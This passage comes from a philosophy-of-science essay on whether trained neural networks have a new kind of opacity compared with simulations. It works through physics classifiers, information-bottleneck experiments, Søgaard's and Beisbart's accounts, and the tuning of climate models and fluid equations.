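They also trained linear networks, which have no hidden layers. On unaltered data for the left-handed boson, a linear network scored only 0.763, but after the mass was removed it scored 0.627, the same as the deep network. The remaining information was therefore close to a linear function of the inputs. The linear network's output had a correlation of 0.90 with the rapidity difference, which made the identification fairly convincing.

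Planing is simple, and removing the mass this way destroys most or all of the performance, whereas adding the mass as an input changes the score by less than a thousandth in either case. But the physicists trained a new network on the altered data, so they measured what information the data made available. To infer what the original network used, they assume at the outset that a deep enough network with enough training exploits nearly all the available information.

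A small example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that 80 per cent of signal events have a high mass and 20 per cent a low one, with the proportions reversed for the background. A classifier that uses only mass is then right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in both classes 90 per cent of high-mass events are fast, but only 10 per cent of low-mass events are. Then 74 per cent of signal events are fast, against 26 per cent of the background, and a classifier that uses only speed is right 74 per cent of the time. After planing in mass, half of each class is fast, so neither mass nor speed helps to separate the classes. The drop to chance would look the same whether the original network had relied on mass or on speed.

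Physicists have encountered this in practice. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) describes using planing to stop a classifier from depending on the mass of a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Flattening the mass distribution also removed most of the discriminating power of another variable correlated with mass.

A trained network can be studied directly using only variables of the data. *Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) gave a network five measured quantities for pairs of muons and deliberately left out the invariant mass. After training, the paper weighted each event in a reference sample by $e^{f}$, where $f$ is the network's output, sorted the events by mass and divided by the unweighted sample. This gave the ratio of new to known physics that the network had learned, plotted against a quantity it had never received. For a Z′ signal, the plot had a peak at the right mass. This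 seems to me a better example for Boge than planing, because the method neither alters the data nor replaces the network.

### Watching the layers instead

For the other half of his pair, Boge chose an experiment on training itself. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each hidden layer as a single variable $T$ and followed two numbers as training went on: how much $T$ reveals about the input $X$, and how much it reveals about the correct label $Y$. They measured both by mutual information,

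$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)},$$

in bits. Plotting $I(X;T)$ against $I(T;Y)$ gives what they call the information plane, and each layer traces a path through it.

The task was small enough to calculate everything. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary values, so there were 4,096 equally likely patterns, and identifying one took 12 bits. The label was a yes or no, which carried about one bit. Because of a symmetry in the rule, the label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to. A layer that recorded only the group would therefore hold at most 6 bits about the input and still preserve everything relevant to the label.

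Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, on different random samples of the patterns. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, from around the 350th pass, they slowly lost information about the input. This second phase, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression, took up most of the training. They attributed it to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches. Once the error is low, they argued, the average gradient is tiny compared with its fluctuations, so the weights drift almost at random. They thought compression largely explained why deep networks succeed on new examples.

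Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. The original networks used the activation function tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with $\max(0, z)$, the function from the "exclusive or" network, the hidden layers showed no compression.

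The explanation lies in how the experimenters calculated the information. A layer's activity varies continuously, and in a network without added noise its mutual information with a continuous input is generally infinite. To get a finite number, they sorted each node's output into 30 bins of equal width. For a single tanh node whose input follows a standard bell curve, about 9 per cent of outputs fall into the two outermost bins when the weight is 1, and about 87 per cent when it is 10. Weights tend to grow during training, so nearly all the outputs end up split evenly between those two bins, and the measured information falls towards one bit. But tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, so in exact arithmetic the node loses no information.

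Saxe and colleagues also found compression in tanh networks when they used the whole training set at every step, which removes the random fluctuations that were supposed to cause it. They found no evident causal link between compression and performance on new data. Later results partly conflict with these findings. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adapt to the network's activity and saw compression even without saturating functions such as tanh. The amount varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better performance on new data. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image-recognition networks, even with tanh. So the two phases are not a general law of training,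 and it is doubtful that they explain much where they do occur.

Boge knows about the criticism and says it doesn't affect his argument, because the study still helped people understand how certain networks learn. But if the compression was mostly an effect of the bins, the original study only tried to reduce how-opacity. He could repair the argument by using the critics' experiment instead, in which Saxe and colleagues kept the task the same, changed the activation function, and explained the difference.

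### Are the two sets of variables really disjoint?

None of these experiments is as pure as the criterion seems to require:

| Experiment | Varied in the data | Varied in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Baldi and colleagues | which features the network received | number of layers and nodes |
| Chang and colleagues | which quantity the weights flattened | linear or deep |
| Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby | number of examples, rule for the labels | starting weights, number of layers, training time |
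| Saxe and colleagues | data set, relevance of parts of the input | activation function, randomness of the updates |

However, Boge can leave a detail out of each of his two cases. The deep networks alone show the effect of planing, so he doesn't need the comparison with linear ones. The two phases also appeared with a quite different rule for the labels, so he doesn't need the particular rule either.

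The data are harder to remove from the information plane, because both of its axes are defined in terms of the data. Boge replies that the input and label stayed fixed and could have stood for anything. The mathematics supports him. If one layer records only whether the first input is on, and another records only whether the second is on, each has exactly one bit about the input. The measure is the same for both layers, so it can't show which feature a network uses.

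But a result from the critics supports the opposite view. Saxe and colleagues built a task in which part of the input was irrelevant to the label. The layers lost information about the irrelevant part during the fitting itself, not in a later phase. Because their *total* information about the input still rose, nobody could have detected the loss without first specifying which part of the input was irrelevant. So at least one fact about how networks learn can be detected only by using a variable that describes what is in the data.

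Better evidence for independence comes from networks that match on one kind of finding but differ on the other. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function but differ in their mutual information. Conversely, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports two networks with the same profile in the information plane, neither showing compression, but widely different success on new data. So knowing a network's function isn't enough to work out its path through the plane, and knowing the path may not be enough to work out the function.

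Boge's claim that what a network learned is independent of how it learned has to be about human knowledge. A person can find out how a network learned and still not know what it learned, or the reverse. The two aren't independent in every sense, because the starting weights, the data and every update together determine the final function. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could derive that function from a complete record of them.

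### The simulated spring passes the test

If the criterion is supposed to pick out something special about networks, simulations ought to fail it. They don't. People who run simulations regularly do sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs to see which ones matter, and numerical analysis, in which they vary the step length or the method of solution. For the spring simulated by the explicit Euler method, the amplitude after $n$ steps is

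$$A_n = (1+h^2)^{n/2}\,\sqrt{x_0^2+v_0^2}.$$

The first factor contains only the step length $h$ and the number of steps, and the second contains only the starting position and velocity. A user can study each factor separately, which fits Boge's picture of a function of two variables better than anything in deep learning does.

Boge could answer that the criterion applies only where something is opaque, and that nothing about this spring is. That answer works for the spring but not for a weather model, because forecasters do sensitivity analysis precisely when they don't know which measurements drive a forecast. He could reply that a forecaster at least knows the equations, but then that knowledge would distinguish simulation from deep learning, and the criterion would be unnecessary.

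Boge's earlier paper with Grünke supports the same conclusion. They denied that networks bring a new kind of opacity, though they already held that the opacity of simulations comes from their complexity, that the opacity of networks comes from the method, and that scientists overcome the two by different means. So they didn't treat a difference in how people remove a kind of ignorance as a sign that the ignorance is new, and it is hard to see why they should have.

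Two methods can also reveal the same hidden fact, so having two methods does not show that two things are hidden. With the two-weight network fitted to the spring, a user can get the frequency either from the weight $p$ or by counting the predicted steps in a swing. These methods have no variables in common, since the first uses one from the network and the second uses one from the data.

Boge would probably reply that his criterion concerns two features of opacity, and that the frequency example has only one. That is fair, but then someone has to establish that there are two features before applying the criterion. A stricter test would ask whether a person who has completely filled one gap still has the other. The frequency fails this test, since anyone who has read it from $p$ learns nothing more by counting steps. How-opacity and what-opacity pass. Planing showed Chang and colleagues that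 the mass mattered but taught them nothing new about the course of training, and they could not have learned about the mass by studying the information plane. The weather model also passes. A forecaster who has shown that shorter time steps make no difference still doesn't know which measurement was responsible for the storm. So Boge is right that the two gaps are distinct, but that doesn't make either of them unique to networks.

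### Methods that need the weights

Many techniques for finding the features a network relies on use its weights. Boge mentions saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. He also cites an earlier protein-folding network whose makers used gradients to find that its predictions drew on sub-structures of the protein. He grants that reducing how-opacity first sometimes helps.

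This weakens Boge's argument less than it might seem to, because he needs only some method that keeps to the data, and mixed methods don't rule that out. Besides, a gradient with respect to the inputs is a property of the function that the network computes, so someone without access to the weights can estimate it by changing each input slightly and observing the output. For the 21 low-level features of the Higgs task, that takes 22 runs of the network per event. Access to the weights replaces these runs with one backward pass, which is convenient for the Higgs task and nearly necessary for an image with a million pixels.

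The weights also fit poorly on the "how" side of Boge's division. He defines how-opacity by the way training alters the function, but the final weights are the result of training. If how-opacity concerns the course of training, then even a method that examines every weight can study what a network learned apart from how it learned it, as with the fitted spring. This leaves open whether such methods succeed for large networks.

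### Naming the feature first

A more serious limitation of planing is that someone has to choose the quantity to plane. Chang and colleagues knew from theory that mass was the only difference between the photon and the symmetric boson. They found the rapidity difference by looking at distributions that physicists already knew to be worth plotting. In *Learning Physics from Machine Learning*, a talk about the method, Chang (2018) listed as open questions whether it extends to many variables, whether it needs physical intuition, and whether it could turn up a useful variable that nobody had thought of.

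Boge accepts this. He notes that the researchers in his examples could recognise the hidden features because the data came from simulations they understood, or because experimenters had already determined the protein structures. He worries about a network that finds something for which physicists have no concept.

In recent work, researchers still mostly ask about known quantities. In *Machine-Learning-Inspired SMEFT Simplified Template Cross Sections* (2026), physicists look for small deviations from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, in collisions that produce a Z boson and a Higgs boson. They give a deep network a long list of momenta, masses and angles to test whether correlations among them would change a measurement designed around two variables, the sideways momentum of the Z and the combined mass of the pair. Their separate statistical analysis of the inputs is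 consistent with the observation that the main deviation follows a direction closely tied to energy. This is a useful check on whether the two variables are enough, but the physicists chose all of the network's inputs.

The unexplained part of the 2014 Higgs result would be hard to isolate by planing, because someone would have to flatten all seven masses at once. Even with only ten bins for each mass, the histogram would have ten million cells, or about one for each of the 11 million events in the published data set. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases one might smooth the histogram or train another network to compute the weights.

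## Is it the same opacity in a larger amount?

Filling a histogram with ten million cells is a problem of quantity. With a thousand times as many simulated collisions, physicists could fill it well enough to plane away all seven masses at once. Some philosophers think everything puzzling about trained networks is a problem of this sort. On their view, there is more to follow in a network than in a simulation, but people are ignorant in the same way.

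Whether they are right depends on what "a new kind of opacity" means. It could mean any of these:

- The opacity has a different source, so that something other than the sheer number of steps causes it.
- People are ignorant of a different thing.
- It takes a different remedy to remove the ignorance.
- The opacity persists in systems small enough for a person to inspect completely.
- It persists even for someone with unlimited computing power.

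Differences in source or remedy are too common to show that deep learning's opacity is new in kind. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, list eight sources of opacity and suggest remedies for each. They separate complexity, which simplification can reduce, from foreign representation, where a system stores information in a form, or about patterns, that people don't recognise. They associate foreign representation mainly with AI systems that formed their representations in training. The remedy is to match those representations to human concepts or, where no concept fits, to invent one. This distinction seems to support Boge, but the list also includes lost knowledge. The example is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use while the last generation of its programmers retires. An old payroll program that nobody can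 read any more has its own source of opacity and its own remedy, but nobody would call its opacity philosophically new. The argument should therefore rest on what people don't know and how much effort it would take them to find out.

### One scale for every method

Beisbart defines opacity as the degree of difficulty that average scientists face when they have just set up a method and used it for the first time. Simulations, particle accelerators and neural networks can therefore all be placed on one scale. He leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation.

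He includes understanding because knowledge of every step isn't enough. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step without seeing that it did so because of the values of three variables one step earlier. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

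Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which gave a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could explain this figure through the computer's electronics, through its computations, or in the model's own terms. The last explanation consists of the climate the model started from, the equations for air and ocean, and the evidence that the computer solved them well enough. It is the only one humans can realistically know, and Beisbart thinks it isn't too hard to get. Understanding is harder, because it requires being able to infer how the rise would change if, say, the scientists treated clouds differently. They can run the model again, but that is slow. He cites about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution version on one type of processor, which comes to 220 days for the whole period.

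Two of the same three explanations are available for a trained network, the one in terms of electronics and the one in terms of computations. The third, in the model's own terms, is missing because nobody wrote down what the network's internal quantities stand for. Users of the climate model know why the result arose but struggle to understand it, whereas users of the network don't yet have the explanation they would need to understand. A small network may still be easier to explore than a climate model in one respect, because it can compute the result of a changed input in a fraction of a second.

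A single scale can add these difficulties together, but the total doesn't show which difficulty a user faces. A letter in tiny handwriting and a letter in cipher might each take a clerk a week to read, which makes them equally difficult, but a magnifying glass helps only with the first. Beisbart doesn't deny this, and he counts it as an advantage of his definition that it allows for several sources and aspects of opacity. So the scale can rank networks as more or less opaque than simulations, but it can't show that they differ only in the amount of opacity.

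### Adding one property at a time

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has opacity of inference if experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It has opacity of training if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. Similarly, a doctor could justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

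Removing a property from a network wouldn't show whether that property causes opacity, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons. Similarly, a book that is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences stays hard if someone shortens the sentences. Søgaard therefore starts with a model that everyone finds transparent and adds one property to it.

One of his starting models is a small decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions. It puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. This is the "exclusive or" again, with colour and shape as inputs. The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence and combines the probabilities. Suppose that half of all objects belong to class 1, and that boxes make up 90 per cent of class 1 but only 50 per cent of class 0. (These are Søgaard's figures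 with a misprint corrected.) A box then belongs to class 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.5} \approx 0.64,$$

and a cylinder with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. To train this model, one only has to count the boxes and cylinders in each class.

His results for the five properties are:

| Property | Enough for opacity of inference? | Enough for opacity of training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
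| Large size | Yes | No | Nobody can hold a million considerations in mind, but each probability still comes from a simple count |
| Continuous values | No | No | Naive Bayes uses them and is transparent when small |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Decision trees are nonlinear and transparent when small |
| Content-free parameters | No | No | People cope well with compound quantities, such as mass as volume times density |
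| Training on small batches in sequence | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter | The final parameters depend on a history that nobody stored |

Søgaard concludes that size explains the opacity of inference. He admits that he can't prove size is the only source, but offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model has this opacity.

The result for size is convincing but incomplete, because a user can understand more of a naive Bayes model with a million parameters than of a network with a million weights. Each parameter of the naive Bayes model has a meaning she can read, such as how often the word "dull" occurs in favourable film reviews. She can't survey them all, but she can sort them and find the words that count most. The network also has too many weights to survey, and she would learn very little from sorting them because she doesn't know what any single weight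 means.

Søgaard directs his verdict about content-free parameters at Boge, but mass is a poor test case for it. Mass has a name, a unit and centuries of physics behind it, so a decision tree with a node for mass stays readable because people already know what the node stands for. Søgaard has shown that a quantity can be compound without being opaque, but Boge was worried about quantities that nobody has interpreted. Søgaard's other examples are better. Programs that sort data into clusters can produce groups that correspond to nothing familiar, yet people usually still class these methods as transparent.

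### Does incremental training hide anything by itself?

The verdict on training in sequence needs a qualification. Take a model with a single parameter $w$, which moves halfway towards each number it receives:

$$w' = w + \tfrac12\,(t - w).$$

If $w$ starts at 0 and receives 1 and then 0, it ends at 0.25. If it receives 0 and then 1, it ends at 0.5. The order matters, and $w$ may never settle, however many numbers arrive. By Søgaard's criterion, this model should have opacity of training. Yet anyone can say exactly how the data produced the parameter. The last number contributes half its value, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. If all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the last ten fix $w$ to within a thousandth, even after a million updates.

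Without a record of those ten numbers, a person couldn't account for $w$ even after two updates. Søgaard partly sees this, since he says that the order of the data is typically not stored and that a complete training history would make the process accessible. But then the missing record explains much of the opacity, and the number and entanglement of the updates explain the rest. When critics say that a long chain of nonlinear steps is hard to follow, he replies that they are really talking about size. The same reply applies to a long chain of updates. If he is consistent, how-opacity is a matter of amount and record-keeping, as Boge conceded from the start.

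Søgaard argues that training history makes no difference to the opacity of inference. Networks start from random weights, so by an enormous coincidence one could start with exactly the weights that another reached by training, and the two would be equally hard to inspect. That is correct, but the same argument would also make written and learned programs equally opaque. A physicist who knows trigonometry could derive 1.990 and −1 as the weights for predicting the spring, and gradient descent could arrive at the same two numbers. Inspection would reveal no difference between the programs, but the physicist would know what her weights mean because she derived them. Søgaard's definition of opacity considers only inspection, so it leaves out the knowledge that people have of a program because they wrote it, and Boge's case rests on that knowledge.

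### Kernel machines, forests and a doctor

Boge presents what-opacity as something special to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this, because people commonly find the same opacity of inference in other learning programs, such as kernel machines, which classify a new case by its weighted similarity to stored examples, and stacked ensembles, which feed the outputs of several models into another model. He argues that if what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ in some subtle way from the opacity of these programs, and Boge doesn't say how.

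The objection seems right that deep networks are not a special case. A kernel machine may also exploit features of the data that nobody specified, and so may the boosted decision trees that physicists used to analyze collisions. But people fit these programs to data too, so the objection doesn't weaken the contrast with simulations such as weather models. Boge can drop the word "deep" and claim that what-opacity comes with flexible models that people fit to data instead of writing down. What-opacity would then be older and more widespread than he suggests.

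Søgaard also compares networks with human experts. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did. Nobody can print out her reasoning, whereas a network's computation is fully explicit, and only its length prevents people from following it. Søgaard therefore considers networks, if anything, less opaque than doctors.

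Søgaard's example supports Boge's position better than his own. Eric wants to know which feature Mary relied on. He couldn't learn this from a complete printout of her neurons, and Søgaard himself says that explanations in terms of billions of neurons aren't useful. Eric might find out by showing her photographs of the same patients with the eyebrows altered, without tracing any of the computations in her brain.

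### Small systems that still puzzle people

Even a system that fits on a page can be opaque, so size is not the only source of opacity. Beisbart gives the example of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Yet one arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable or repeating pattern, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned that from the rules without running them.

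Small networks can behave in a similar way. Let a layer with two hidden nodes compute

$$y = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. A network of ten such layers has only twenty hidden nodes and uses the same few numbers in every layer, but its output zigzags between 0 and 1 in 1,024 straight pieces. An input of 0.3 gives 0.8, and an input of 0.301 gives about 0.22. Someone who notices that each layer folds the interval in two understands the general shape, but still has to do the calculation to explain why 0.3 produces a high output and 0.301 a low one.

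Søgaard could answer that a thousand steps or ten layers is a kind of size. But "size" would then cover parameters, layers, steps and the number of pieces in a graph, and the hypothesis that no small model is opaque would be almost true by definition.

These examples don't help Boge much either, since a person designed both. They show that people can inspect a system completely and still be puzzled by it, whether or not it was trained. And where training did produce a small network, as with the 41 parameters for the spring, a patient person could find out what it had learned. Opacity that persists in small systems is therefore a poor sign of a new kind of opacity.

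### An explanation with eleven million premises

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, go further than the other critics and argue that complexity doesn't make networks any less explainable. They apply four philosophical accounts of scientific explanation to a network that classifies mammograms by breast density. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. When it sorted 8,977 other images into four categories, its classifications matched expert assessments 77 per cent of the time.

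On the oldest of the four accounts, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and particular facts. For one mammogram, the premises would be the numbers that encode the image, the layout of the network, all its weights (around eleven million in a network of this design) and the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises. Adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, so a complex network is as explainable as a simple one. The other accounts give similar results. One can explain the network's accuracy statistically through its training and data, trace the signals as a causal process, or describe the nodes and layers as a mechanism. They conclude that complexity impairs only people's *understanding* of the explanation.

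This is a useful correction to loose talk of networks as inexplicable, but it has serious drawbacks. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation is still an explanation if it contains irrelevant material, such as the claim that someone put a hex on the salt before it dissolved. It is also doubtful that the weights of a single network amount to anything like a law. The deduction works just as well for the 23 per cent of test images on which the network and the experts disagreed. It doesn't help a radiologist who suspects that the network responded to a mark on the film rather than to the tissue, although the premises somehow contain the answer.

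Whether networks count as explainable also depends on the choice of account. Prasetya (2022) replies that they are not explainable on a fifth account, the unificationist one, on which a good explanation derives many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. On the other four accounts, though, simulations and networks are both explainable, since the thousand steps of the simulated spring also form a valid deduction. Explainability in this sense doesn't depend on whether the people involved know what the model contains.

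### What is the model for?

Transparency also depends on what the designer meant a model's parts to represent. In the late 1940s, the economist Bill Phillips built a hydraulic model of a national economy, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represented money. Users could see what each part stood for because Phillips had built it for that purpose. A digital computer can run a model of almost anything, so its instructions alone don't determine which parts of a program represent which parts of the world. Somebody has to decide that for both simulations and neural networks.

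Some neuroscientists hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors. They build networks whose levels are meant to correspond to levels of processing in the cortex. Engineers who build face-recognition programs use related mathematics but don't assign such roles to the levels of their networks. The neuroscientists' networks seem more transparent, and this difference seems to come from their makers' aims, not from the computation.

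This removes some of the mystery from deep learning, because engineers never tried to make the internal quantities meaningful. But a purpose only determines what is relevant to know. A biologist may decide to use AlphaFold2 to understand folding as well as to predict it. Her decision makes the network's features relevant to her, but she still doesn't know what they are, so by Humphreys's definition the network becomes more opaque to her.

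### Laplace's demon repeats the training

Boge and Grünke argue that the difference between simulations and networks is how much control scientists have over their development. Scientists repeatedly intervene to improve a simulation, whereas an algorithm adjusts a network's weights automatically during training, and the finished network retains no trace of the stages it went through. Boge and Grünke regard the resulting opacity as "different in kind" from the opacity that complexity causes in simulations, but not as unique to machine learning.

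This contrast is doubtful if it compares a single simulation run with a single training run. Nobody guides the 617th step of the simulated spring either. Scientists intervene between runs, and so do people who train networks, when they change the number of layers or the learning rate. The makers of a network do give up choosing the parameters' values, and so they lose the knowledge of what those values are for. Some makers of simulations also give up part of that choice when they tune free parameters to observations.

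To test how deep an opacity goes, Boge and Grünke add a third level to Humphreys's ordinary and essential opacity. Fundamental opacity holds for every agent at all times, whatever the agent's nature:

$$\forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i_p\,\big(N(X,t)=n \rightarrow (R(i_p,X,t)\wedge\neg K(X,i_p,t))\big).$$

$N(X,t)=n$ means that agent $X$ has nature $n$ at time $t$, while $R$ and $K$ again stand for relevance and knowledge. They let an agent's nature vary with time because a person might one day change hers, for instance by adding hardware to her brain. They cite a possible case of fundamental opacity, Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which a particle has an exact velocity that no experiment could reveal.

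Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if a person *cannot* know all its relevant elements, and Boge and Grünke replace "cannot" with "never does". Awkwardly, a five-line program that someone needs to understand but never reads would then be essentially opaque to her. The problem matters less at the fundamental level, where the definition covers agents with far greater powers.

Boge and Grünke give Laplace's demon as an example of such an agent. It could repeat every update from the training data and the initial weights, so they conclude that the opacity of training, like that of simulations, is contingent rather than fundamental.

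The demon does need those records. In the one-parameter model, starting at 0 and training on 1 and then 0 gives 0.25, but so does starting at 1 and training on two zeros. If the demon has only the final value, it can't work out which of these happened, however much computing power it has. Simulations can lose this kind of information too. In the Game of Life, many patterns die out and leave the same empty grid.

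The demon could overcome what-opacity as well as how-opacity. With access to the network and the data, it could change every input in every possible way and repeat the planing experiment for any quantity it could define. Boge and Grünke point out that carrying out an algorithm isn't the same as having insight into it, but they think being able to examine every step would give the demon an excellent basis for insight. They suspect that only model-opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world mechanism behind the data, might remain for the demon.

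So neither how-opacity nor what-opacity is a new kind of opacity if a new kind has to survive unlimited computing power. But that standard is very strict, and it treats different kinds of problem alike. The demon could count the grains of sand on a beach and also decipher a lost script, but deciphering is not a larger amount of counting. A more informative question is what a human physicist would gain if she had the demon's speed for a day. She could work out the consequences of models that she and her colleagues had already written down for the ATLAS simulation, whereas with the network for the heavy Higgs boson she could begin to find out what information it had used from the low-level features that is missing from the seven masses.

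## Do simulations also contain content that no designer chose?

The argument that training hides what a network has learned (what-opacity) assumes that the makers of a simulation, by contrast, know the content from which its results follow, because they wrote it. This is true of the simulated spring, but less obviously true of a climate model, in which scientists write the equations and then adjust some of the numbers until the output resembles the Earth's climate.

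*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why climate modellers have to adjust their models. A global model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide. The equations of fluid motion determine how air moves from box to box. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers add a simplified recipe for their average effect, called a parameterisation, and neither theory nor observation fixes all the numbers in it. Tuning means choosing those numbers so that the output comes acceptably close to selected observations. Of 23 modelling centres that answered a survey in 2014, 22 said they did this.

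Small adjustments to a climate model can have large effects. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre on balance. If a modeller changes this cooling by one watt per square metre, or 5 per cent, the average surface temperature in the model shifts by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 kelvin, which is comparable to the warming of about 1 kelvin observed since the start of the industrial era.

### A correction that doubled the warming

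In 2013 climate modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished correcting several programming errors in their atmosphere model. They soon found that its climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, had risen from about 3.5 kelvin to about 7, a value nobody had chosen. The increase came from low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight and now thinned rapidly as the simulated world warmed.

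The old version had already warmed more than the real Earth over the twentieth century, and the new one would clearly do worse. The modellers didn't want to put the errors back, so they decided to tune the sensitivity down to about 3 kelvin (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020, *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*).

The standard way of measuring sensitivity is to quadruple the carbon dioxide and follow the model for 150 years, after a preparatory run that takes weeks or months of real time. That was too slow for trial and error. Instead, the modellers ran the atmosphere by itself for ten years above an ocean that they had warmed by 4 kelvin, which took one night. They measured $\lambda$, the change in the planet's radiation balance per degree of warming, and scaled the known sensitivity of the old version:

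$$\text{sensitivity} \approx 3.5\ \text{K} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda_{\text{new}}}.$$

In the corrected model $\lambda$ was about half as large as before, hence the estimate of 7.

The most effective control turned out to be the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the air around them. Increasing it tenfold removed most of the extra sensitivity. Mauritsen and Roeckner explain that with little mixing, nearly all the low cloud sat in the lowest kilometre of air, which dries out in a warmer climate. With more mixing, some of the cloud formed higher up, where the air becomes moister, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Other changes later pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 kelvin, and the group made further adjustments that lowered it to about 2.8. On average, a hundred simulations with the tuned model followed the observed warming very closely.

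Mauritsen and Roeckner understood another parameter less well. It sets the humidity at which clouds begin to form well above the surface, and it was almost the only one that could bring enough rain to tropical land. They write that it is "unclear to us how this effect works mechanistically."

This procedure resembles training. The modellers compared output with data, changed some parameters, and repeated the comparison until they were satisfied. But they adjusted only a few parameters, rather than hundreds of thousands, and each had a defined role before it was tuned. Even the puzzling one is a humidity threshold. The modellers don't know how a threshold they wrote down leads to rain over land, much as someone can know the rules of the Game of Life without being able to predict what a pattern will do.

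### Friction in a frictionless spring

Tuning can also damage the modeller's knowledge of what she wrote. The simulated spring shows how. With steps of 0.1, the explicit Euler method made the swings grow by about half a per cent per step. Suppose that the user doesn't know this. She sees that the real weight keeps swinging by the same amount, so she adds a friction term with an adjustable strength $c$:

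$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,x_n - h\,c\,v_n.$$

The swings now change in size by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - hc + h^2}$ at each step. That equals 1 when $c = h$, so tuning leads her to a friction of 0.1. The simulated weight then keeps swinging equally far, and its frequency is within 0.05% of the correct value. But the spring has no friction, so the parameter called "friction" is compensating for an error in the method of solution.

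Then she buys a faster computer and reduces the step to 0.01. This makes the method more accurate, but with $c$ still at 0.1, the swings shrink to about 1 per cent of their size over the same time. Hourdin and colleagues report the same problem in climate modelling, where improving one part of a model often makes its results worse because earlier tuning had compensated for the flaw that the improvement removed.

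Hasse and Lenhard, in *Boon and Bane*, think this happens throughout simulation, even in fields with good theory. Adjustable parameters make models useful that would otherwise fail, but adjusting them disguises flaws without removing them. Their main example is the van der Waals equation, which relates the pressure $p$, temperature $T$ and molar volume $v$ of a fluid:

$$p = \frac{RT}{v-b} - \frac{a}{v^2}.$$

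$R$ is a universal constant. The parameter $a$ stands for the attraction between molecules, and $b$ stands for their repulsion, or roughly the space they take up. Both parameters have to come from measurements of the fluid, and Hasse and Lenhard warn that the value of $b$ depends strongly on which measurements one uses.

Above a critical temperature, carbon dioxide no longer has distinct liquid and gas phases. According to the equation, $b$ should equal both $RT_c/8p_c$, where $T_c$ and $p_c$ are the temperature and pressure at the critical point, and a third of the molar volume there. The first formula gives about 43 cubic centimetres per mole and the second about 31. If $b$ really measured the size of the molecules, the two would agree. The simple form of the equation is wrong in detail, so $b$ takes whatever value makes up for the equation's errors on the data at hand.

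Hasse and Lenhard describe worse cases. Some models of liquids place the molecules at fixed points on a lattice, as in a crystal, and contain parameters called interaction energies. In a crystal, one could compare those energies with independent measurements. In a liquid, the molecules move constantly, so the fitted values have no physical meaning, although people still call them energies. Modern equations for fluids may have 30 or more adjustable parameters, and van der Waals's equation has more than 400 variants that nobody can sort on theoretical grounds.

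From this they conclude that there is a "continuous transition" between physical models and correlations, which are formulas fitted to data with little or no theory. They give neural networks as an example of the correlation end, because a network's structure is generic and its fitted parameters determine nearly everything.

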